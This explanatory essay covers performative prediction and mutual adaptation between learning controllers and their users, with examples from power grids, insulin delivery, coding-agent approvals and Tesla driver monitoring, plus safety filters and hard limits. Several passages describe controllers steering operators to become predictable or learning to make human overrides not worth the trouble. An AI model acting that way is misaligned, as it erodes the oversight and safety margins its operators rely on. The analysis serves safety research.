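Perdomo and colleagues describe how people respond with a distribution map, which gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model. In the copying example, the map is the rule that operators accept 10 + 0.5 times the setting. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units on average, where ε is the map's sensitivity. In this example, ε is 0.5.

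A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it has induced produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. A stable model is not always optimal. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because the chance is then 75 percent. But a forecast of 83 percent has a slightly smaller average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. It overstates the chance, which is then 77 percent, but it also makes the event more certain and so easier to predict.

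In *Performative Prediction*, a survey named after the original paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this second route to accuracy "steering", as opposed to "learning". A controller could steer its operators toward accepting everything, since operators who do so might be the easiest to predict.

In the copying example, 20 is both stable and optimal because the controller predicts the average exactly there. Neither property makes it safe, because both depend only on how well the controller predicts its operators, and that calculation doesn't include the safe setting of 12. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The company could check its records every month and find no reason to change the controller.

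### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

ε < γ/β

Both γ and β describe the error that training tries to minimise. On a plot of this error against the controller's setting, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the curve bends. A sharp bend gives the curve a well-defined lowest point, whereas a small change in the data can move the lowest point of a nearly flat curve a long way. β limits how much a change in the data can tilt the curve.

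The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start one unit apart, their data differ by at most ε. That difference changes the slope of the error curve by at most εβ, which moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the retrained models are closer together than the originals. Each further round brings them closer, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

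For a controller that minimises squared error, such as the copying one, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The table varies how strongly operators respond to the last setting.

| Operators accept | After 1 update | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, whatever the setting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 + 0.5 × setting | 10 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20 |
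| 10 + 0.9 × setting | 10 | 27.1 | 46.9 | 71.8 | 100 |
| 10 + 1.2 × setting | 10 | 36.4 | 99.3 | 395.8 | never |

*Megawatts above 800, starting from 0.*

The third row meets the condition, so retraining converges, but it converges to 900 megawatts, a load at which the line fails on a hot day. The two-variable margin model could also converge to an unsafe point. Convergence is slow here, and the load is still rising after a year of updates. Someone who checked only whether the changes were getting smaller would correctly conclude that the system was settling down, but would not find out that it was settling at an unsafe load.

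The condition also depends on the controller's objective. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the error changes linearly with the model's setting, so the best setting is always at one end of the allowed range. Even a very weak response from people can then make the setting jump from one end to the other at every update.

They also simulated a bank that retrained a credit model while applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but did not converge when they responded strongly. The financial records were real, but a formula generated the applicants' responses, so the simulation tests the mathematics more than it shows how people behave.

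### People who improve the advice

The operators in the copying example always push the load up. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, also consider people who improve a model's advice. One example is a healthcare company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses because finding out what each patient really had would cost too much. The doctors then use the model, and the company trains the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help.

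Their main tool is the collaborative characteristic function, which gives the average quality of the decisions people make with advice from a model of a given quality. If the advice scores 70 out of 100 and doctors who use it score 80, the next model will score 80, assuming it copies them perfectly. If doctors using that model score 85, the one after will score 85, and so on. This is an upward learning path. If doctors who get advice worth 60 make decisions worth only 55, the path leads downward instead. Either path ends where people's decisions are as good as the advice.

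Repeated retraining may be able to settle at several points, not all of them safe. Suppose doctors slightly improve any model that scores between 60 and 90, and slightly worsen any model that scores between 30 and 60. A company that starts with a model at 65 will end up near 90, while one that starts at 55 will end up near 30. Both final models agree with the doctors almost perfectly, so they would score equally high on a test of agreement. To tell whether its model was getting better or worse, a company would have to establish the true diagnosis for at least some patients.

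Sühr and colleagues estimated part of this function with a puzzle whose true answer they could compute. People chose which of 18 items to pack in a knapsack, trying to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. They had three minutes for each of ten puzzles. The researchers analysed data from 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Some received no advice, and others saw solutions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72 to 92 percent of the highest possible value.

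On average, people did at least as well as the advice at every level tested. Those with the worst model scored 89.4 percent, compared with the model's own 72 percent. Those with the best model scored 92.6 percent, which was not distinguishable from the model's own score, so the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 percent. Retraining would therefore mostly improve the model, and a company could have started with a poor model and finished with a good one without ever knowing the right answers.

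The gain from the whole process over having no model would be much smaller, only about one point, because people without advice scored 90.9 percent in the comparable group. Some people submitted solutions worth less than the model's, even though the screen showed both values. If they had always chosen the better of the two, the process would have settled at a higher score.

Bonuses did not improve scores. The researchers paid different groups nothing extra, or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70, and average scores stayed between 88.6 and 90 percent. But they varied the bonus only for people without advice, so money might still change how carefully people check a model. These bonuses also rewarded good answers, which a grid operator's bonus for delivering more power might not.

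Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers, to avoid running one experiment after another, and joined the measured points with straight lines. The 92 percent is an estimate of where the process would stop if each new model copied people perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably follow a different path.

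The result is hard to apply to the control room mainly because knapsack players could see the value of every solution they tried, which is probably why they corrected bad advice so well. An upward path is less plausible for a grid operator who can't see her margin.

### Habits, other controllers and lost trust

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This is unlikely in a control room, where operators who have run the line at 840 megawatts for five years may treat a request for 850 differently from operators who are used to 800. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets people's response depend on their current behaviour as well as on the model. It gives conditions under which retraining still converges, and studies groups that adapt at different speeds.

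Habit can delay the rise in load without reducing it. Suppose operators in the copying example move only halfway each month from what they last accepted toward 10 + 0.5 times the setting. The load then passes the safe level of 812 in the fourth month instead of the second, but still settles at 820. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that Brown and colleagues judge a model by the long-term error it would have if it stayed in use, which a short trial may not reveal.

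*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) describes cases in which training on data from earlier models, as well as the latest one, improves convergence. This is useful if the stable point is a good one, but reaching a load of 820 sooner doesn't help when the load should be 812.

Several controllers can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose the same operators work on two lines with identical controllers, and the load they accept on each line is 10 plus 0.6 times that line's setting plus 0.6 times the other line's setting. If engineers hold one controller at 0, the other settles at 25. If both learn, raising both settings by 1 raises the accepted load on each line by 1.2, so the loads never settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work showing that several learners can converge, but the conditions concern the learners' joint effect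 on the data, and a company that tests one controller at a time will not measure that effect.

Operators might stop listening to a controller that misled them. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players lose trust in a forecaster whose predictions turn out wrong. Every player risks a loss unless enough of them contribute to preventing it. Contributing means giving something up, so players contribute only if they expect the group to be exactly one contributor short.

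Suppose a group of ten needs five contributors, and everyone believes the forecast. If it predicts seven contributors, each person concludes that the others will manage without them. If it predicts three, each concludes that the effort is hopeless. Nobody contributes in either case, so the retrained forecast predicts zero contributors, which proves correct. Only a first forecast of exactly five avoids this outcome. Góis and colleagues prove that in large groups where everyone depends on everyone else, retraining for accuracy almost always ends with no contributors, in at most two steps.

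The forecaster is then perfectly accurate, so people have good reason to keep trusting it. When Góis and colleagues instead had a forecaster maximise people's welfare in a group of three, it generally had to make some inaccurate predictions. Trust fell until the forecaster had to restore it, and then fell again. In this model, a forecaster loses trust when its forecasts are inaccurate, whether or not they do harm. The copying controller at 820 would not lose trust this way, because it correctly predicts what operators will accept. Real operators might still stop trusting it for other reasons, such as seeing the line overheat.

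### Abrupt responses and harm along the way

A sensitivity below 1 also requires that small changes in the controller cause only small changes in behaviour, but real responses can be abrupt. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offered help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Graduation rates jumped at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a student's prediction could make a large difference to whether that student graduated.

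An alarm could have the same effect in a control room. Suppose the alarm sounds when the controller's setting reaches 830 megawatts, and operators accept 840 megawatts when it is silent but only 810 when it sounds. A controller that sets each month's level to the average load accepted the month before will alternate between 840 and 810 forever. No setting is stable, because operators never accept exactly what the controller chose.

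Farina and Perdomo show that a mixture of models can be stable even then. They consider learning methods whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such a method has produced gives a mixture that is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with time. The result extends to several learners and to responses that depend on history. For squared error, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest month is one such method. In the alarm example, it would bring the controller close to 830, the level at which the alarm sounds.

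This strong mathematical result makes endless swings look more avoidable than the earlier theory suggested. But the controller hovers around 830 because of where engineers put the alarm, and it would hover around an unsafe level if they put the alarm too high. A mixture is also stable only on average, and the line can fail at the highest load in the mixture because it carries one load at a time.

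Even a controller that converges to a safe load may be unsafe before it gets there. Suppose settings are measured in megawatts above 800, and wary operators accept 20 − 0.8 times the last setting. The response is below 1 in size, so retraining converges, to a load of about 811 megawatts, just under the safe level of 812. But the first updates set the load to 820, 804, 817, 807 and 815 megawatts, and the line runs above 812 in six of the first twelve months. If one of those months is the hottest of the year, people could lose power before the controller settles.

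## Has joint drift been observed where both sides learn?

Models show that mutual learning could use up a safety margin, but they do not show that this has happened in a real system. A convincing real case would need evidence that people changed their behavior and that the controller changed as a result. It would also need a measurement of the safety margin and a comparison with what happened when only one side could adapt.

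Without that comparison, one side alone might have used up just as much of the margin. Several studies that look relevant don't even show that the controller adapted to its users. The models that advised the knapsack players were never trained on the players' answers, the autopilots in the pilot experiments adapted to damaged aircraft rather than to people, and nothing suggests that Volvo updated its software because of the drivers in the Boston trial.

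### A game against a learning machine

The clearest evidence of two-way adaptation comes from a simple laboratory game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023). Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action, *h*, and on a hidden action by the machine, *m*. The machine had a different function to minimise, ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*², which is lowest when both actions are zero. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

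In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action during play at one of seven speeds. Play settled near a Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine and at a point that was better for the person with the fastest. The machine's best reply to any *h* is to set *m* equal to *h*, so a person facing a fast machine could choose *h* with that reply in mind. In the two-variable model of the transmission line, the speed of adaptation doesn't change where the two sides settle, but it did in this experiment because people took the machine's reaction into account.

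In the second experiment, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and adjusted its own rule accordingly. People then changed how they responded, and the cycle repeated. This also led to a better outcome for the person and a worse one for the machine.

In the third experiment, by contrast, the machine tried reacting slightly more or less strongly to the person, and kept adjusting in whichever direction lowered its own cost. By the end, its cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible. People were still making the bar as short as they could given the machine's reactions, but those reactions cancelled whatever people would have gained by moving away from the machine's preferred point. A grid controller rewarded for delivering power might similarly learn to react to overrides in ways that make them not worth the trouble, while each of the operator's decisions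 would still look sensible.

People changed their behavior, and in the second and third experiments the machine changed its rule in response. The slowest machine in the first experiment barely adapted, so that condition nearly serves as a comparison in which only the person learns. But the game had no safety margin. Whether mutual learning helped or hurt the person depended on the machine's algorithm.

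Robots that learn from their users adapt in a similar way. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes an exoskeleton that offers its wearer several ways of walking and uses their feedback to choose the next ones. The wearer may be getting used to the device at the same time, so the preferences it learns could be changing. The review finds that when robots show people what they have learned, people can teach them better and trust them more, and the two can adapt to each other. More trust might lead someone to stand closer to a moving robot arm. Researchers could measure that distance over several months, both with robots that keep learning and with robots that have stopped.

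### Insulin pumps that adjust to their users

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor tracks their glucose and an algorithm sets the dose that a pump gives them. Too much insulin makes glucose dangerously low. Most commercial systems still need users to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrates in them. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, notes that users often misjudge the carbohydrates or don't announce meals, which worsens their glucose control after eating.

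Joint drift could arise here if a user stopped announcing breakfast and an algorithm that learns from her mornings then started giving insulin before she ate. Her records could look excellent until the day she skipped breakfast. If a unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 2 millimoles per litre, two unneeded units that day would take it from 6 to 2, which is dangerously low. A real system would cut the dose as her glucose fell, so the drop would probably be smaller.

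Results with simplified meal entry are mostly good. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which adolescents who chose one of three preset meal sizes kept their glucose in the target range 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent with carbohydrate counting, a difference of about an hour and a half a day. With another system, users enter only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. Among 165 children and adolescents, those using it gained 10 percentage points of time in range over 13 weeks compared with standard care.

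Skipping meal announcements may make little difference to glucose control in the short run. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes 16 adolescents who used exact, rough and no announcements for three days each. Time in range was between 79.9 and 83.3 percent in every condition, though the trial was too small to detect modest differences. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people ate small breakfasts with and without announcing them, and the change in their glucose after four hours did not differ significantly. People who already skip doses can gain a lot from automation. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* reports that 30 adults who had been omitting mealtime insulin spent more time in range after a year with an automated system, without spending more time with low glucose.

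None of these studies shows people announcing fewer meals as they come to trust the system. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users and found that the automation was on for a median of 94.2 percent of the time, with no significant change over the year. That suggests steady reliance, but the study included only people with more than a year of data, which leaves out anyone who gave up early. Users could also have left the automation on while announcing fewer meals.

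A six-month randomised trial by Kovatchev and colleagues comes closest to two-way adaptation in daily life. According to *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, the researchers built a "digital twin" of each user, a computer model of that person's glucose, and used it to re-optimise the insulin settings every two weeks. Users could also replay past days to see what different settings would have done. *From narratives to numbers and back* adds that users changed their settings in response and spent significantly more time in range. Both sides therefore adjusted, but neither paper separates the effect of the software's adjustments from that of the users' own, or reports whether users became less careful about meals.

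### Coding agents and automatic approval

AI coding agents write and run code on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's own agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

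Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 21 percent of turns when approval is automatic, but only 1 percent when they approve each step, because they can refuse a bad step instead. If all sessions have the same number of turns, increasing the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20 to 40 percent raises interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent more from the start than people who stopped after ten.

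The agent also changed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It seems more likely that the agent improved than that staff became less careful, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic has also changed the product in response to users' behaviour. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who approve actions all day stop paying close attention, and presents auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping approval.

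Both sides adapted here, with Anthropic's product designers making the changes to the controller. It is unknown whether this reduced any safety margin. One could measure that by the share of harmful actions that take effect before anyone can stop or undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible in a sample from agents that other companies had built on Claude. It did not report how that share, or the share of harmful actions that people missed, changed with experience.

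### Tesla's changing demands on attention

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is partial automation that the driver must supervise. Tesla has loosened its demands on drivers in the US and tightened them in Europe. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, relaying a report by Electrek, says that US drivers have not had to hold the wheel since Tesla switched to monitoring them with a cabin camera in 2024, and that the company has recently relaxed its reminders there. In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved an update that warns drivers earlier and requires them to hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

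The driver's attention is a large part of FSD Supervised's safety margin. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* cites continuous and strict monitoring of the driver, and Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes active monitoring and intervention by the driver as primary. Relaxing the attention reminders therefore risks reducing that margin unless the car has improved enough to compensate. Hurd (2026) also reports, in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, that Tesla's software now keeps trying to recover from some errors that used to make it hand control back immediately. Drivers see fewer failures as a result, which would probably make them trust the system more.

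Some drivers reportedly pay no attention at all. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a US congressman asking regulators whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos show that it can fail, but not how often or whether failures have become more common. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* cautions that this had not been independently confirmed.

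Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection, and it may have saved a life* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that cars using the system in Europe were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven cars, over 100 million kilometres. Even if correct, that figure compares the system with manual driving, so it doesn't show how stricter reminders compare with looser ones. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council has asked RDW to publish its safety evidence and a description of the monitoring.

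It is also unclear whether Tesla relaxed its reminders because drivers had changed, because customers disliked the reminders, or because its cameras had become better at detecting where people look. The stricter European update included measures against misuse, so Tesla may have responded to careless drivers there by requiring more of them, which would tend to limit drift.

| Case | Did people change? | Did the controller change because of them? | What was the outcome? |
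|---|---|---|---|
| Bar game | Yes | Yes | Better for the person in two experiments, worse in one |
| Robots that learn from users | Yes | Yes | Better teaching and more trust |
| Insulin trial with digital twins | Yes, in their settings | Probably | More time in range |
| Coding agents | Yes, with experience | Partly, through product design | More success on hard tasks |
| Tesla's attention demands | Unclear | Unclear | No suitable comparison |

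These cases show two-way adaptation, but none shows a safety margin shrinking because both sides were learning, and none compares the margin with what it would have been if only one side had adapted. The good outcomes are evidence that mutual learning is not always dangerous, but only weak evidence that it is safe, because average results can improve while the safety margin for rare adverse events shrinks.

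### The missing experiment

Researchers could look for joint drift by putting control-room operators in a simulator for six weeks and randomly assigning them to one of four groups. Half the operators would be free to decide when to check the line, when to override the controller and how much extra load to accept. The rest would follow fixed rules for all three. Within each half, some would work with a controller that learns from their records and others with one that keeps its starting policy.

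Each week, the researchers would take the loads that were actually running and calculate how far they were from failure on a hot, windless day. The operators would not experience that day, because a fright could change their behaviour. Suppose the average margin shrank by these amounts over the six weeks:

| | Frozen controller | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained operators | 2 MW | 14 MW |
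| Free operators | 12 MW | 38 MW |

*Hypothetical results.*

The 2 megawatts lost when neither side adapts would come from something else, such as rising demand. Letting the operators adapt adds 10 megawatts to the loss, and letting the controller learn adds 12, for a total of 24. The group where both adapt loses 38 megawatts, and the other 14 come from the two adaptations reinforcing each other.

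The researchers would need about 36 operators in each group, or 144 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, if losses vary between operators with a standard deviation of 15 megawatts. Recruiting that many licensed operators for six weeks would be expensive.

Six weeks is also short for a process that might take years. Updating the controller after every shift would give it 30 updates, as many as the grid company's controller gets in two and a half years, but the researchers couldn't speed up the operators' learning in the same way.

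A fifth group would help show whether the controller's response to each operator matters. These operators would also be free, but their controllers would learn from someone else's records. They would see the load change about as much as the operators whose controllers learned from them, but their actions would not affect the next update. If they lost just as much margin, the extra 14 megawatts would come from people reacting to a changing controller, rather than from the controller also learning from them.

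## Which limits should learning and personal settings be unable to change?

Nobody has yet measured whether mutual learning uses up a safety margin, but a company can still limit the possible loss by setting a safety floor, a minimum margin that neither learning nor a user's settings can reduce. On the transmission line, the company could cap the load at 850 megawatts, which leaves a margin of at least 50 megawatts on a hot, windless day.

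Engineers often protect a margin with a penalty instead, which lowers the controller's reward as the load gets closer to the boundary. Suppose the controller earns $10 an hour for each extra megawatt, and loses $0.10 times the square of the megawatts above 850. Its best load is 900, because beyond that another megawatt costs more than it earns. If distant power becomes cheaper and each extra megawatt earns $30, the best load is 1,000, where the line fails even on an ordinary day. A larger penalty would make this rarer, but a large enough saving would still outweigh it. A hard limit of 850 would prevent the controller from exceeding that load, however large the saving.

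Some learning methods keep the average violation below a set budget. That isn't a floor either, because a controller could offset an hour at 1,000 megawatts with a hundred hours at 800.

### How a safety filter works

One way to enforce a hard limit is a safety filter, a separate program between the learning controller and the equipment. It works in four steps:

1. The learning controller proposes a command.
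2. The filter uses current measurements to predict what the command would do.
3. If the system would stay in its safe set, the filter passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the system in the safe set, or with a fixed backup such as braking.

The safe set contains only the states from which the system can still avoid failure. A car one metre behind a truck at 100 km/h hasn't crashed, but it is outside the safe set because its driver couldn't avoid a crash if the truck braked hard.

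Updates must not be able to change the filter, or it becomes another part of the learned policy. Engineers also have to decide what the controller learns when the filter replaces one of its commands. If they train it only on what happened after the replacement, it gets no data on the consequences of its own bad commands and may keep issuing them. Recording the original command and penalising it would train the controller to stay away from the limit, and the filter would still enforce the limit if that training failed.

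### A following distance in numbers

A control barrier condition tells the filter how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Let *B* be the distance to that edge, so that the system is safe while *B* is zero or more. The condition is

rate of change of *B* ≥ −*k* × *B*

where *k* is a positive constant that engineers choose. With a *k* of 0.2 per second, *B* can shrink by at most 20 percent of its current value per second. The permitted rate falls as *B* does, so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

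For a car that must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, *B* is the gap minus two seconds' travel. Suppose the car is going 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the vehicle ahead 25. The gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, and each unit of acceleration reduces *B* by another 2, because a faster car needs a longer gap. The condition then becomes

acceleration ≤ (0.2 × *B* − 5) / 2

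| Gap | *B* | Highest permitted acceleration | If the controller proposes +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40 m | +1.5 m/s² | The filter allows it |
| 80 m | 20 m | −0.5 m/s² | The car brakes gently |
| 60 m | 0 m | −2.5 m/s² | The car brakes firmly |

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If the radar overestimates the gap by 5 metres, the filter permits 0.5 m/s² too much acceleration, so at 80 metres the car would hold its speed instead of braking. Engineers can subtract the largest likely error from every reading, but this won't help if the sensor misses the vehicle.

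It also depends on the brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, and the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The condition then requires the car behind to brake at up to 6.8 m/s². If worn tyres on a wet road allow only 4 m/s², the car will hit the vehicle ahead even though the filter has worked as designed.

A filter for the transmission line would need an equally good estimate of the load at which the line fails. Without one, it could keep the load from ever exceeding 850 megawatts, and the line could still fail at 840.

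### Limits already in force

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets drivers stop watching the road on motorways and similar roads. It sets a minimum following gap that grows with speed, from 1 second at about 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or nearly 27 metres, at 60 km/h. If another car cuts in, the system may briefly follow more closely, but it must restore the gap at the next opportunity. Even a legal minimum needs this exception, because no controller can stop other drivers from cutting in.

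UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance, in which the driver remains responsible, so many of its requirements concern the driver. For example, the system must check that the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. A UN forum approved new rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*.

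Grid companies keep each line below a thermal rating and normally run the network so that losing any one line or power plant would not overload the rest. Under North American standards, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring a load back below a limit meant to prevent cascading blackouts.

These limits are reliable only if their assumptions hold. In August 2003, three major power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while carrying about 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, early in a blackout that cut power to some 50 million people. The ratings were based on the assumption that the utility had kept the trees trimmed.

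### Tesla's speed offset

European regulators have spent much of 2026 arguing about a limit on a personal setting in Tesla's FSD Supervised. Drivers can choose a speed offset, the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit it has detected. When the Dutch authority RDW approved the system in April, the maximum was 50 percent, so the car could go 45 km/h where the limit was 30. Traficom (2026) explains that the car keeps adapting its speed to the situation, rather than holding the higher speed constantly as cruise control would. A second function lets the car follow the speed of other traffic when it can't reliably detect the limit.

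Because the system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, the Netherlands used an EU procedure for new technology. The applicant has to show that the system is at least as safe as existing rules require. An EU committee then votes on whether to approve it for the whole bloc. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

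On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the committee reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. According to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE, the administration warned in its letter that systematic speeding "risks undermining the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". The agency that represents Sweden on the committee was still working out its position in June. In September, the European Transport Safety Council argued in a press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), that the offset was already illegal.

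CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech* reports that Germany's transport minister compromised with Tesla in autumn 2026 on a maximum of 10 percent over the speed limit, and promised to support EU approval on that basis. The ministry reasoned that slightly exceeding the limit can help traffic flow, according to MotorBox's *Tesla FSD, la Germania ora spinge per il via libera UE*. Sweden and France had wanted the excess removed.

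In November, RDW announced that it had approved changes to the system, including the new name Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes RDW's 3 November statement that the margin "was +50%" and is now at most +10 percent. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW said that Tesla had requested the changes, that they were minor, and that it had found no adverse effects.

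If crash risk grows with the fourth power of speed, as in the earlier example, a car going 50 percent over the limit has about five times the risk of one at the limit, while a car going 10 percent over has about 1.5 times the risk. On that assumption, the change substantially reduces risk for drivers who used the full offset, but still leaves a real increase over driving at the limit. The reset may matter as much as the cap, because drivers have to choose the higher speed again on every trip instead of letting it become normal.

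UA.News reports that the later update requiring hands on the wheel above 130 km/h also makes drivers separately confirm a maximum speed above the one displayed, and that the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red when the car exceeds the limit. Holding the wheel also addresses Traficom's worry that drivers with their hands off would need an extra step to take back control, perhaps while the wheel was turning.

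These changes did not settle the dispute. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported on 2 December that, according to a European Commission letter, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. By then, twelve member states, most recently Italy, had recognised the Dutch approval. The committee may vote on 15 December. If it rejects the system, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

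The publicly available safety evidence doesn't show how large the offset should be. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* cites a Dutch statement that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". At five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate on Dutch roads, the expected number of deaths over that distance is only about 0.1, so the absence of a fatal crash is almost no evidence about fatal risk. Comparing less serious crashes at different offsets would be more useful.

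### Should the driver decide?

There is a reasonable case for leaving speed to the driver. Drivers can exceed the limit in any car, even with cruise control on, and they are legally responsible. Denmark's road authority made this argument when asked about speeding, and Estonia approved the system for the same reason, although an official there remained concerned about speeding. EU law takes a similar approach to ordinary cars. New cars must have intelligent speed assistance, but drivers can override it or switch it off. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements for it.

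The car can also get the limit wrong. If it reads a 50 sign on a side road while travelling on a road with a limit of 100, it could slow down dangerously. Tesla adds that a car keeping strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding.

A misread sign seems a poor reason for a large offset, though. Even 50 percent above a false limit of 50 km/h is only 75, and the same setting would let the car pass a school at 45 km/h after correctly reading a limit of 30. The driver needs a quick way to correct one mistake, such as pressing the accelerator. The traffic-flow argument is better, but it supports only a small offset, mainly on busy roads where other cars are going faster.

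Legal responsibility also applies mostly after the fact, and people outside the car bear some of the risk. Traficom notes that speeding is very common in Finland and expects it may be with this system too. A driver has to keep pressing the pedal to speed, but can set an offset once and speed on many roads. It therefore makes sense to cap the offset more strictly than the pedal, which leaves the driver in control without making speeding automatic.

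The function that follows other traffic may need its own cap. If many cars use it, and much of the traffic around them runs the same software, a small increase in speed by some could lead the others to speed up too. The offset can't drift upward, because it is relative to the detected limit.

### A cap in the margin model

The two-variable model of the operator and the controller can show how much a cap might achieve. As before, each would use 10 megawatts of the 100-megawatt hot-day margin if the other used none. Suppose each now uses another 0.9 megawatts for every megawatt the other uses (*a* = *b* = 0.9). Without a cap, their combined use would settle at 200 megawatts, so the line would fail on a hot day long before use reached that level.

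If engineers cap the controller's share at 15 megawatts, the operator's target becomes 23.5 megawatts (10 + 0.9 × 15). Together they settle at 38.5 megawatts, and the line carries 838.5 megawatts.

| Time | Used without a cap | Used with the controller capped at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 52 | 36 |
| 7 | 101 | 38.5 |
| At rest | 200 | 38.5 |

*Megawatts; time in the model's units.*

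The cap breaks the loop because once the controller has used 15 megawatts, it can't respond further to the operator, so she has nothing new to respond to. The engineers can choose a useful cap without knowing *a* or *b* exactly. Even if *a* were 2, a cap of 15 would keep the total to 55.

But the cap doesn't limit the operator or her employer. If a new bonus raised the amount she would use alone from 10 to 72 megawatts, she would use 85.5 in response to the capped controller, and the total would pass 100 even though the controller stayed within its cap.

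A limit on the load would be safer than a limit on the controller's share, because a filter that blocks any command above 850 megawatts applies to the controller, the operator and a manager giving orders by phone. The filter should have an emergency exception, since briefly overloading one line may prevent a larger blackout. Grid companies already give many lines a higher emergency rating for a limited time, and the filter could allow loads up to that rating, time them and report every use.

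### When everyone operates at the limit

People may treat a limit as a target. Suppose the load used to vary evenly between 800 and 860 megawatts from day to day. After the company adopts 860 as a hard limit, managers see every lower load as wasted capacity, and the line carries 860 every day. If the failure point unexpectedly drops to 850 one afternoon, the line is certain to fail, whereas before the limit it would have failed on only one day in six. An outage on such an afternoon is now six times as likely, even though the load never exceeds the limit.

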